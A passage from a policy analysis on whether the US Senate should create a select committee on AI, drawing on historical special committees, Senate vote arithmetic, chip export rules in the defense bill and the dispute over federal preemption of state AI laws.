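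Executives liked the roadmap much more than advocates did. IBM's chief executive praised it, while reactions from civil society groups were "almost uniformly negative", according to Tech Policy Press. Hickok and Rotenberg counted one mention of data centers in the roadmap, a suggestion that a federal agency ask about their energy use in a voluntary survey. Two and a half years later, data centers were the AI issue voters cared about most, which suggests that consulting invited experts was not a good way to find out what would bother the public.

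### What Schumer said in 2026

In a May 7, 2026 letter, Schumer asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin for a plan by July 1 to protect state and local governments from hackers using frontier AI (Senate Democrats, 2026). About a month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Schumer wrote that researchers expected such models to be widely available within six to twelve months. He also complained that the department had suspended funding for the center that shares threat information with local governments.

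Schumer's letter to Mullin is well informed and asks six specific questions, including who will fix vulnerable systems and how small jurisdictions will get access to testing. Schumer has clearly kept following AI, but as minority leader he could not compel Mullin to answer.

In September Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the government tests frontier models before release, how it keeps advanced chips out of China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and election systems against AI-enabled attacks. "Innovation must be coupled with serious guardrails," he said, adding that Congress might need to act if the administration did not. The local news report *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) notes that his statement gave no date for the briefing and proposed no legislation. It is not clear whether the briefing took place.

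On September 14, within days of Gallego's letter calling for a select committee, Schumer requested a private briefing for the whole Senate, as he had in 2023. Classification was a good reason for privacy, and as minority leader he had few other tools. But officials can choose what to disclose in a briefing, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena if they leave something out.

Unlike Van Hollen, Schumer does not appear to have published a reply to Hickenlooper's November letter. His spokesperson promised only "comprehensive legislation". Schumer may have told Hickenlooper more in private, since he built support for his reelection as leader mainly through private conversations with senators, and any promise of a committee made in those conversations would not be public.

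His clearest statement about AI came on December 7, six days after the caucus reelected him. In an interview reported in Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026), he sorted the party's agenda into three groups:

- The first consists of "simple things that you can draft", including a ban on stock trading by government officials, restored health insurance tax credits, a repeal of Trump's tariff increases and a higher minimum wage.
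- The second is "medium-term" work that needs more time in committee. Stricter guardrails on AI are here, along with expanding Medicare and Medicaid and breaking up monopolies in the food industry.
- The third is a set of long-term goals, such as immigration and tax reform, for a possible larger majority after 2028.

Hickenlooper asked for a day-one plan and did not get one. Schumer's order of business is also hard to reconcile with Van Hollen's 100-day target and suggests that the "comprehensive legislation" is not close to finished, since a finished bill could have gone in the first group. Schumer called the agenda a first draft, so AI could still move up, but it will have to compete with issues he thinks won the election.

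Both supporters and opponents of a select committee could cite the interview. Schumer expects AI bills to work their way through committees, apparently the existing ones. But if he does not plan to bring an AI bill to the floor early in the year, a select committee would cause much less delay than its critics fear, and its sponsors could present it as a way to use the waiting time.

### Another process run by the leader

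Schumer could repeat his 2023 approach in January with almost no preparation, since he would only need to choose a few senators from each party and start meeting. Republicans could not filibuster the group, and no committee chair would lose a bill to it. The new group would also begin with detailed drafts such as MONITOR and SAFE AI, whereas the first had to start by explaining the technology. If the senators spent their time combining those drafts into one bill, they could finish much faster than last time.

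But an informal group cannot issue subpoenas or take sworn testimony. In 2023 that hardly mattered, because executives were eager to talk about AI in general. Now senators need information the companies would rather not share, such as unpublished safety tests and the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The group would have to ask a standing committee to demand it.

It would also depend on Schumer's attention, and he announced on December 6 that he will not run again in 2028, according to PBS News' *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028* (2026). His term ends in January 2029, along with the 120th Congress, and the next leader might have no interest in continuing. A select committee with no end date would keep its staff and files after he left. But a leader who won't face voters again may be more willing to give floor time to a difficult bill.

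Schumer will need four Republican votes to pass an AI bill, down from nine in 2024, and Democrats will control the House. He could use that advantage by telling the committee chairs now which week in 2027 he is reserving for the bill. The 2024 bills never had such a promise, and making one would not require a new committee.

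## Whether earlier special-purpose committees helped produce law

The Senate set up a temporary committee on the Year 2000 computer problem in 1998, and the House set up one on global warming in 2007 and another on China in 2023. None of these committees could report bills, but members of the Year 2000 and China committees helped pass laws, mostly by working with standing committees. The climate bill linked to the global warming committee did not pass the Senate.

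These cases are hard to interpret because Congress usually creates such a committee when a subject is already urgent, and it is more likely to pass laws on urgent subjects even without a committee. A law passed a year later is therefore weak evidence that the committee helped produce it. It helps to know who wrote the bill and whether similar bills had failed before.

### The Year 2000 committee

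Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have read 2000 as 1900. On April 2, 1998, the Senate created the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem to study the danger to government and business and recommend legislation. It had four Republicans, three Democrats and a budget of $575,000 a year, according to Government Executive (1998). Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists 16 staff. At least seven of them were on loan, judging by the U.S. Senate's record of a March 1999 debate.

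The committee was unusually bipartisan. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, was chairman, and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was vice chairman. An interest group staffer quoted in Government Executive's *Senate Year 2000 Technology Problem Committee at a Glance* (1999) called it "very nonpartisan". The Senate voted 92 to 6 to give it more money, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00029*.

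In less than two years, the committee held 35 hearings, wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, and published two reports before the deadline. It also took credit for helping to pass two laws. The first, in October 1998, limited the liability of companies that shared information about their Year 2000 problems in good faith. Bennett introduced the Senate bill, which the Judiciary Committee handled. The second, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over computer failures. Dodd helped negotiate it, but the Senate version came out of the Commerce Committee.

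This is the best precedent for Hickenlooper's claim that a select committee could complement other committees. But both laws protected companies from lawsuits, and businesses wanted them. The main AI bills would give companies more obligations, so they will meet much more resistance.

The Year 2000 law closest to AI regulation let financial regulators examine how banks and other institutions were preparing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999). It passed in March 1998, shortly before the special committee was created. The committee joined work already under way in Congress. Bennett had held hearings on banks' preparations as chairman of a Banking subcommittee, and a House subcommittee had held the first hearing on the wider problem in April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

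The committee may have affected companies more than legislation. It argued in its final report that the letters helped move responsibility from technical staff to top executives. This is plausible, but the committee was assessing its own work. A similar committee on AI would have less of this effect, because AI company executives already spend much of their time on the technology.

The committee's estimates are also a warning for AI. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips (small computers built into other equipment) would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Many countries that started their repairs late also had fewer problems than the committee expected. The committee still judged that the roughly $100 billion Americans spent on preparations was justified. That may have been right,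 given what people knew at the time, but a law based on the early estimates could have required a lot of unnecessary work. So it would be valuable for an AI committee to keep checking its estimates.

The committee closed on February 29, 2000, as planned. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* described this as an exception to the saying that "nothing is so permanent as a temporary government committee." Bennett had an advantage that the chair of an AI committee would lack, because everyone knew when the work had to be finished.

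### The global warming committee

Nancy Pelosi announced a select committee on energy independence and global warming in January 2007, soon after becoming speaker of the House. She stressed that it would have no power over legislation, hoping to avoid a fight with the chairs of existing committees. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, still attacked the panel, calling it "about as useful as a fish with feathers", according to E&E News' *Pelosi's first band of climate 'misfits'*.

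Pelosi and Dingell reached an agreement by February 6, according to *New Climate Committee Shows Congressional Commitment* (2007), a statement by NRDC, an environmental group that welcomed the deal. The House approved the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming on March 8. Its founding resolution, quoted in the committee's *About Us*, gave it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". The dispute had lasted about two months, even though Pelosi had conceded the main point at the start.

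Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the committee. It held 80 hearings and briefings between March 2007 and December 2010, according to GovInfo's *Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming*. It could issue subpoenas, and voted in 2008 to demand documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. Every member also sat on a committee that could handle related bills, so members could use what they learned when working on those bills.

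Congress raised fuel economy standards in December 2007, but the select committee probably deserves little credit for the law. Markey had campaigned for higher standards for years before the committee existed, and Dingell negotiated the final terms with Pelosi.

A better test came after the 2008 election, when House Democrats replaced Dingell as chair of Energy and Commerce with Henry Waxman, a Californian who wanted strict limits on emissions. According to EESI, an environmental policy institute, some people thought the select committee was no longer necessary, but Pelosi kept it for another term. In June 2009 the House passed a major climate bill by Waxman and Markey, 219 to 212.

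The select committee existed in both 2008 and 2009, so it cannot explain why the House passed a climate bill only in the second year. The new chair of Energy and Commerce is a better explanation, though Democrats had also gained seats and the presidency. This suggests that the choice of Commerce chair matters more for AI legislation than a new panel without power over bills. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair, has already sponsored AI legislation, so Schumer does not need a select committee to bypass her.

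The Senate never voted on the climate bill, and the committee ended when Republicans took over the House in January 2011. Four years of hearings and briefings did not produce enough votes in the Senate, which counts against Hickenlooper's argument about attention. But the test is imperfect, because the country was recovering from a deep recession and the committee belonged to the House. A Senate committee would at least educate members who could vote on a bill in the Senate.

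### The China committee

The House created its select committee on China on January 10, 2023, under a Republican majority. The committee's job is to "investigate and submit policy recommendations" on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the reference page *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. The page lists 12 Republican and 11 Democratic members in 2026. Like the global warming committee, the China committee cannot report bills.

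Members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party have had more success. On March 5, 2024, its chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it the following week. Congress then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on April 24.

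The TikTok law is the strongest evidence that a select committee without legislative authority can speed up a law. Other bills aimed at TikTok had stalled in 2023, but this one passed in seven weeks. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi supplied a text that both parties could support, but they also needed a cooperative standing committee and a package that the Senate was determined to pass. President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement in 2025.

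The committee's other proposals moved more slowly. In December 2023, it released a bipartisan report calling for a "reset" of economic ties with China (Taipei Times, 2023). In September 2024, the House passed 25 bills on China during what supporters called China Week, which The Washington Times (2024) presented as the culmination of the committee's hearings, reports and letters. But nearly all of those bills did not pass the Senate, according to *The 119th Congress and China* (2025), a review by the consultancy The Asia Group.

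The select committee spent much of 2024 negotiating over limits on American investment in Chinese technology, one of the major proposals that failed that year. California Insider's *US-China Competition Underscores House-Approved NDAA* reported that a year later the House put similar limits in the annual defense bill, covering Chinese AI companies among others. They became law that December. The select committee deserves part of the credit for its persistence, but senators had been working on such limits since 2021, two years before the committee existed.

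The House Select Committee on China is still active, and on August 4, 2026, it published an investigation into three Chinese telecommunications companies (FDD, *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*, 2026). It still relies on other committees to approve bills. In June, it welcomed a bipartisan bill on trade crimes that had just passed the Judiciary Committee (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

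An AI committee could have more trouble writing bipartisan bills than the China committee. Many members of both parties regard the Chinese government as an adversary, so a tough position on China is often politically safe. An AI law, by contrast, would regulate American companies that employ voters and give money to campaigns.

### House committees that could report bills

Gallego wants an AI committee that could write laws. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority* examines four earlier House committees that were temporary and could report bills. The House created three of them to produce one piece of legislation each, on offshore oil and gas, energy, and a homeland security department, and all three did so.

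The 1977 House select committee on energy is the most useful model for AI. President Carter had sent Congress a plan that fell under the jurisdiction of five standing committees. Speaker Tip O'Neill gave each committee its own part and a deadline of July 13. The select committee's chairman then combined their work into one bill, which the select committee reviewed in three days. It could recommend amendments to the full House but could not change what the standing committees had written. This limit protected the standing committees' authority, and the House still got a single bill, which it passed on August 5.

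Three-quarters of the select committee's members came from the main committees that handled the subject. John Rhodes, the Republican leader, had promised to appoint members "who will want legislation, and not those who do not want it". But the Democrats met privately before each session to decide which amendments to accept, and Republicans complained that they had no real say. The Senate divided the plan into five bills, and the two chambers took almost a year to settle their differences. The plan survived a crucial procedural vote in the House by 207 to 206. Carter signed what Congressional Quarterly called "remnants" of the original plan.

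The homeland security committee of 2002 was faster, with nine members, all party leaders, and only four hearings. Twelve standing committees sent it recommendations on President Bush's plan for a new department. The select committee ignored many of them and approved the bill 5 to 4 on party lines. The House passed the bill on July 26, just over five weeks after creating the committee. Bush signed the final law in November, after an election that some members saw as the voters' judgment on the bill.

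In 2003 the House created a broader committee, on homeland security, with 50 members, including the chairs of nine other committees, and a budget of about $11 million for two years. It considered only seven measures. Both it and the standing committees held oversight hearings, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that it seemed to be at a disadvantage. Its main achievement was a set of recommendations for reorganizing the House, including the creation of a permanent homeland security committee.

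The 2002 and 2003 committees are a useful comparison because both covered the same subject in a Republican House. The smaller 2002 committee had a bill to finish and the leadership's full support, while the 2003 committee had far more money but no comparable task. Giving an AI committee authority over all AI bills would risk repeating the 2003 committee's experience.

### How overlapping committees affect homeland security

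The strongest argument for concentrating authority over AI comes from Congress's response to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks. In July 2004 the commission recommended that Congress create a "single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". Each chamber gave one committee the lead on the subject, but neither took enough authority away from its other committees, according to testimony published by House Rules Committee Democrats (2014).

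*There's just one Department of Homeland Security*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, reports that more than 90 committees and subcommittees still claim authority over some part of the department, and that consolidating them is the only major recommendation of the commission that has not been carried out. Other counts range from 86 in 2003 to 108 in 2012, but the counts did not all use the same method, so they are a poor guide to the trend.

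Power and publicity explain much of this. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, found that congressional leaders, under pressure from powerful chairs, kept the divided system. Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011) quoted Peter King, the New York Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that "different committees see different opportunities to get their moment in the sun". AI now offers at least as much publicity, so senators should expect the same behavior.

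The harm from the overlap is harder to establish. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that the department spent the equivalent of 66 work-years answering Congress in 2009, which was only roughly 0.03 percent of the time of its more than 200,000 employees. Contradictory instructions from different committees are probably a bigger problem. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chair, also said that oversight by many committees tends to lack rigor.

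Congress still legislated quickly despite the overlap among committees. The House sent its bill on the commission's recommendations to 13 committees, yet the final law, which reorganized the intelligence agencies, took effect less than five months after the commission's report. Leaders wanted the law badly enough to get it through a crowded committee system. This weakens Gallego's argument that divided committees are the main reason for delay on AI.

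The homeland security case supports the worry about duplicate work. If the Senate adds an AI committee without changing the other committees' jurisdiction, companies and agencies will have one more committee to answer to.

### What political scientists have found

David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) helps explain why overlap between committees is so persistent. It distinguishes the authority written into a chamber's rules from the authority that committees gain through precedent. The parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, sends a bill on a new subject to the committee whose existing work is closest, and later bills on that subject tend to go to the same committee. King compared changes in House rules with earlier decisions about where to send bills and found that the changes mostly confirmed what precedent had already established.

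King mainly studied the House, but Senate committees also build up claims to jurisdiction through precedent. If this applies to AI, Commerce's claim gets stronger every time it receives another bill on frontier models, so a select committee would be easier to establish now than in five years.

*The Evolution of Legislative Jurisdictions* (Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and Michael MacLeod, 2000) used records of congressional hearings since the 1940s to measure how many committees shared each subject. It found that committees' jurisdictions kept changing and that new issues were an important source of overlap. *Structure and Opportunity* (Adam Sheingate, 2006) studied hearings on biotechnology, which, like AI, is a new technology with uses in many industries. It argued that committee boundaries limit who can take up a new issue but also give ambitious members openings to claim it.

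Dividing authority over an issue among several committees can be healthy. Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) traces how critics of nuclear power, who had found few openings at the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gained influence as more committees held hearings on the subject. An AI committee with sole authority might similarly make it easier for companies to keep critics out.

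But overlap can also weaken Congress as a whole. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin used a survey of federal executives to compare the influence of Congress and the White House over agencies. They found that Congress had relatively less influence over agencies that answered to more committees. This is a good reason to give one committee the lead in overseeing a future AI regulator. The finding applies less to AI companies, which do not take instructions from the president either.

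None of this research measures whether a temporary committee makes a law more likely. Researchers can count hearings and use surveys to measure influence, but they can't observe the same Congress with and without a select committee.

### Which features went with results

| Committee | Could it report bills? | What it had at the start | Closest legislative result | Months from creation to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
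| Offshore oil and gas (House, 1975) | Yes | A bill | New rules for offshore drilling | 41 |
| Energy (House, 1977) | Yes, with limits | A presidential plan | Five energy laws | 19 |
| Year 2000 (Senate, 1998) | No | A fixed deadline | Two laws limiting lawsuits | 7 and 16 |
| Homeland security (House, 2002) | Yes | A presidential plan | A new department | 5 |
| Global warming (House, 2007) | No | A broad subject | A climate bill that passed only the House | None |
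| China (House, 2023) | No | A broad subject | TikTok and investment laws | 15 and 35 |

The six cases are too few for statistics and were not randomly chosen, but having a specific task seems to have mattered more than having formal power. The committees with a bill, a plan or a deadline all ended up with a law. The China committee began with a broad subject, but its clearest success came when two members wrote a narrow bill.

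Legislative authority was useful for combining the work of several committees, but the Year 2000 and China committees helped produce laws without it. Support from standing committees mattered more for them. The number of hearings was a poor guide to whether a committee helped produce law. The global warming committee held 80 hearings and briefings and no law resulted, while the homeland security committee of 2002 helped produce one after only four hearings.

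Bipartisan leadership helped the Year 2000 and China committees. The energy and homeland security laws passed after bitter party fights, but the president at the time supported both laws. Senate Democrats do not have presidential support on AI, so they should give more weight to the bipartisan cases.

Gallego's six-month target is therefore possible but unlikely. Only the homeland security committee's main bill became law that quickly, and the committee started with a president's proposal. The first Year 2000 law came close, but it was a much smaller measure than any of the main AI bills. An AI committee would have the best chance if the Senate gave it a few existing drafts, such as MONITOR and SAFE AI, and a deadline for combining them. Hickenlooper has a much broader committee in mind.

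Most of these examples come from the House, where the speaker can set deadlines for committees and a majority can limit debate. Schumer cannot do either alone. But Senate rules let the majority and minority leaders jointly move to send a bill to several committees, with a time limit for each. The rules also limit debate on that motion to two hours. If Thune agreed, Schumer could use much of O'Neill's method on an AI bill without creating a select committee.

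## Whether AI rules could pass the Senate and be signed

An AI bill in the next Congress will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. It will then need either Trump's consent or eleven Republican senators to override a veto. A modest bill seems able to attract four, but eleven seem unlikely to support rules that Trump strongly opposes. Passage therefore depends largely on what Trump would accept in exchange for a single national rule replacing state AI laws, which he has wanted since 2025.

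### How many Republicans each step needs

Altimari and Lesniewski (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, put the new Senate Democratic caucus at 56. House Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 seats. If every member votes, the arithmetic is:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
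| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Pass the bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 of about 176 |

Ending debate takes 60 votes, three-fifths of all senators in office, so a Republican who skips the vote does not reduce the number needed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members who vote, so if six Republican senators stayed away, 63 votes would be enough instead of 67.

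This assumes that Democrats vote together. Schumer could lose five of them on final passage and still have 51 votes, but to end debate he would need another Republican vote for every Democrat who refuses. The new senators from Texas, South Carolina and Kansas might well hesitate to support a licensing system for AI companies.

Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it. This happens if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. That way, he could tolerate a popular AI bill without endorsing it.

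### Why budget reconciliation would not help much

Reconciliation is a special procedure for budget bills. It limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so 51 votes are enough to pass a bill. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that directs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts.

The limits come from the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Money for the government's AI testing center would probably survive an objection, and a fee on very large training runs might too. A requirement to get approval before releasing a model almost certainly would not.

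In 2025, Republicans found a partial way around this by rewriting a ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money, though the Senate later removed it. Democrats could similarly try to tax AI models that no outside evaluator had tested. But if the tax worked, companies would have their models tested and the tax would raise almost nothing, which would support an objection that the revenue was incidental.

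The bigger problem is that Trump can also veto a reconciliation bill. The procedure avoids the need for four Republican senators to help end a filibuster, but overriding a veto would still take eleven. Reconciliation would therefore help only with an AI measure that Trump wanted and Senate Republicans were determined to block, and there is no obvious example.

### The defense bill and its chip rules

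Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for more than half a century. Members who can't get a vote on their own bill often try to attach it to the defense bill, because opponents then have to reject the whole package to stop it. The defense bill still needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but many Republicans want it to pass.

The current bill is a test of this route. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing condemned them as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip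 Sales to China*). Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, which the government still lets into China case by case.

Mills reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, while Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profits could override national security (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). On November 17, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for a "clean" defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

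Lawmakers and advocates thought the scandal over Jensen Huang had made the chip measures more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reported that Scott, as chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text.

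To stop the chip rules, Trump would have to veto the entire defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A separate AI bill seems very unlikely to get similar margins.

This makes the defense bill the best vehicle for AI rules that Trump opposes, but it has two drawbacks. First, the earliest defense bill that Democrats will control from the start is next year's, and Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so a rule attached to it would probably not become law until the end of 2027. Second, the leaders generally want the committees that handle an added provision to agree to it. Scott's approval mattered because the Banking Committee oversees export controls. Rules on testing frontier models would need the Commerce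 Committee's approval, and a select committee with authority over AI bills would add another chair who could say no.

AI rules added to a defense bill also have to be related to defense. Export controls are plainly about security, and so are tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Jack Reed, the likely chair of Armed Services, supported federal oversight of those risks in 2024. Rules on electricity prices or hiring software would be much harder to justify in a defense bill.

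Spending bills offer a more limited way to pass AI rules. For example, Congress could bar the Justice Department from using its funds to sue states over their AI laws. Republicans would resist, but they would have trouble justifying a lapse in government funding to keep those lawsuits.

### What committees can do without a new law

Committees can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses without Trump's approval. If an AI company refuses to hand over documents, the Senate can vote to have its lawyers ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The statute that allows this does not cover most refusals by executive branch officials acting in their official roles, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute those officials for contempt. Senators will therefore find it easier to get safety test results from the company that ran the test than from the agency that reviewed it.

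Democrats have a different kind of leverage over agencies, because a simple majority decides whether to confirm a nominee. They could hold up nominees to the Commerce Department until the department explains how it judges AI models.

Pressure can sometimes change policy without a new law. On November 16, though Congress had not passed anything, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. An administration can write such a rule in weeks, but it can also withdraw it, which is the main reason to want a law.

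### Where Senate Republicans stand

In mid-September, Republican senators had no common position on AI. The subject did not get an in-depth discussion even at their policy lunch on September 15, several senators told Roll Call for *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Their views ranged widely:

- **Josh Hawley** wants the Energy Department to test advanced models. He said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he would like to "firm it up".
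- **John Thune** was working with Amy Klobuchar on a bill that he considered the "right approach". According to aides, it builds on an AI innovation and accountability bill that the two got through committee in the last Congress.
- **Ted Cruz** was also working on the Thune-Klobuchar bill. He said the Commerce Committee was "working hard" on a possible session to vote on AI legislation, but added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"
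- **Thom Tillis** of North Carolina rejected Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax", but wanted industry to regulate itself first and Congress to put some of the results into law.
- **John Barrasso** of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, did not see a proposal that was ready for a vote.

Tillis is retiring, so Democrats cannot count on his vote in January. Four other Republicans have put their names to AI safety proposals: Hawley, Todd Young, Shelley Moore Capito and Jerry Moran. But Capito favors a voluntary approach, while Hawley wants heavy fines. Four votes for voluntary guidelines look easy to find, but Hawley is the only one of the four who has sponsored a bill that clearly requires testing.

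Thune and Cruz may matter most. If they agreed to a bill with Klobuchar, most of their colleagues could support it without much political risk, and Trump would find it awkward to veto. It would probably also be the weakest bill under discussion. Maria Cantwell was not part of the talks in September. As chair, she would have to decide whether to hold out for independent testing or accept a bill that could pass.

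### What Trump has said he would accept

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump set the goal of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous, and put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept them. He also asked advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules but leave in place state laws on child safety and states' own use of AI, along with most rules on data center infrastructure.

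By September 2026 he was arguing against federal rules as well. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, Roll Call reported.

Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The steps were voluntary, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump,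 top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord has no penalties, and Nvidia is unlikely to police the other signatories because it sells them chips. But one sentence in the accord, which Trump signed, could be useful to Democrats, because it leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will eventually "codify these steps". The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, which is more than Trump seemed willing to ask of them in mid-September.

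His comments on Schumer are less consistent. In late November he wrote that it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer as leader, but on December 1 he said Schumer "deserves it" and "did a good job", ABC News reported. Neither comment helps much in predicting what he would do with an AI bill.

### The dispute over state laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state laws, but an executive order alone does not. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked state AI laws when he had only given instructions to federal agencies. The agencies can sue or withhold money, but a judge may rule against them.

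Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's law on frontier models takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The companies' complaint is reasonable. They usually release one model nationwide, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone, and 50 different reporting systems would waste a lot of effort. Democrats reply that Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so overriding the states now would replace some rules with none. Democrats have the better argument until Congress passes such a law. If Congress adopted strong standards, the case for letting every state add its own would be weaker, though states could still respond faster to dangers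 Congress missed.

Democrats have not always insisted on keeping stronger state laws. In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Trahan's latest version drops the override.

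### What a bargain might look like

In June the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age verification in exchange for Congress blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected to the online safety measures. Democrats who care most about frontier AI also had reason to refuse, because they would have given up state safety laws and received nothing on the safety of frontier models.

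A more promising deal would replace state safety rules with federal rules on the same subject. Congress could write the accord's outside audits into law, add government standards and penalties, and let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. In return, states could not set their own safety rules for frontier developers for a few years, but they would keep their laws on children, consumer fraud, employment and data centers.

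Trump would have to accept binding rules after arguing that companies could police themselves. Democrats would have to stop California and New York from enforcing some of the strongest AI laws in the country, and trust a Commerce Department that Trump controls until January 2029. They could reduce that risk by delaying the override of state laws until the federal standards were in force and by giving it an end date. Without an end date, a later Congress would need to pass another law to restore the states' power, and 41 senators could block it.

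Cantwell and Trump both left some room for compromise. Roll Call paraphrased Cantwell as objecting to an override of state laws "if a federal standard is too weak", and Trump was willing in his order to spare state laws on child safety and data centers. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans about a national standard suggest.

Even so, a deal in 2027 looks less likely than not. Democrats may prefer to let states keep legislating and wait for a different president, and Trump may think the accord is enough. The companies have more reason to hurry, because each new state law makes a single federal rule more valuable to them. If they asked Trump to accept binding tests in return for that rule, a deal would become much more likely.

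### Industry money

AI companies disagree about regulation and have spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, a political group that favors one national standard and opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards. These were early commitments and not totals for the election, but they roughly show the funding gap between the two sides.

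Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both signed Trump's accord, so its language is acceptable to companies on opposite sides of the election spending. That improves its chances of becoming law, but it also suggests that the language does not require very much of the companies.

Nvidia appears to be losing the chip dispute in Congress, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and had direct access to Trump. It was unlucky that a scandal broke during its campaign, and AI developers may not face anything similar when Congress votes on testing.

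### What this means for a select committee

A select committee needs roughly the same four Republicans as a bill, but not Trump's signature. It would also be an easier vote for those Republicans, since Young or Moran could support investigating frontier AI without taking a side on state laws or telling a company what to do. Democrats could get around a filibuster by using their majority to change how the Senate applies its rules. That would be enough to create a committee, while an ordinary AI bill could still be vetoed. But changing how the rules are applied would be more drastic than necessary if Democrats could reach a deal with Thune.

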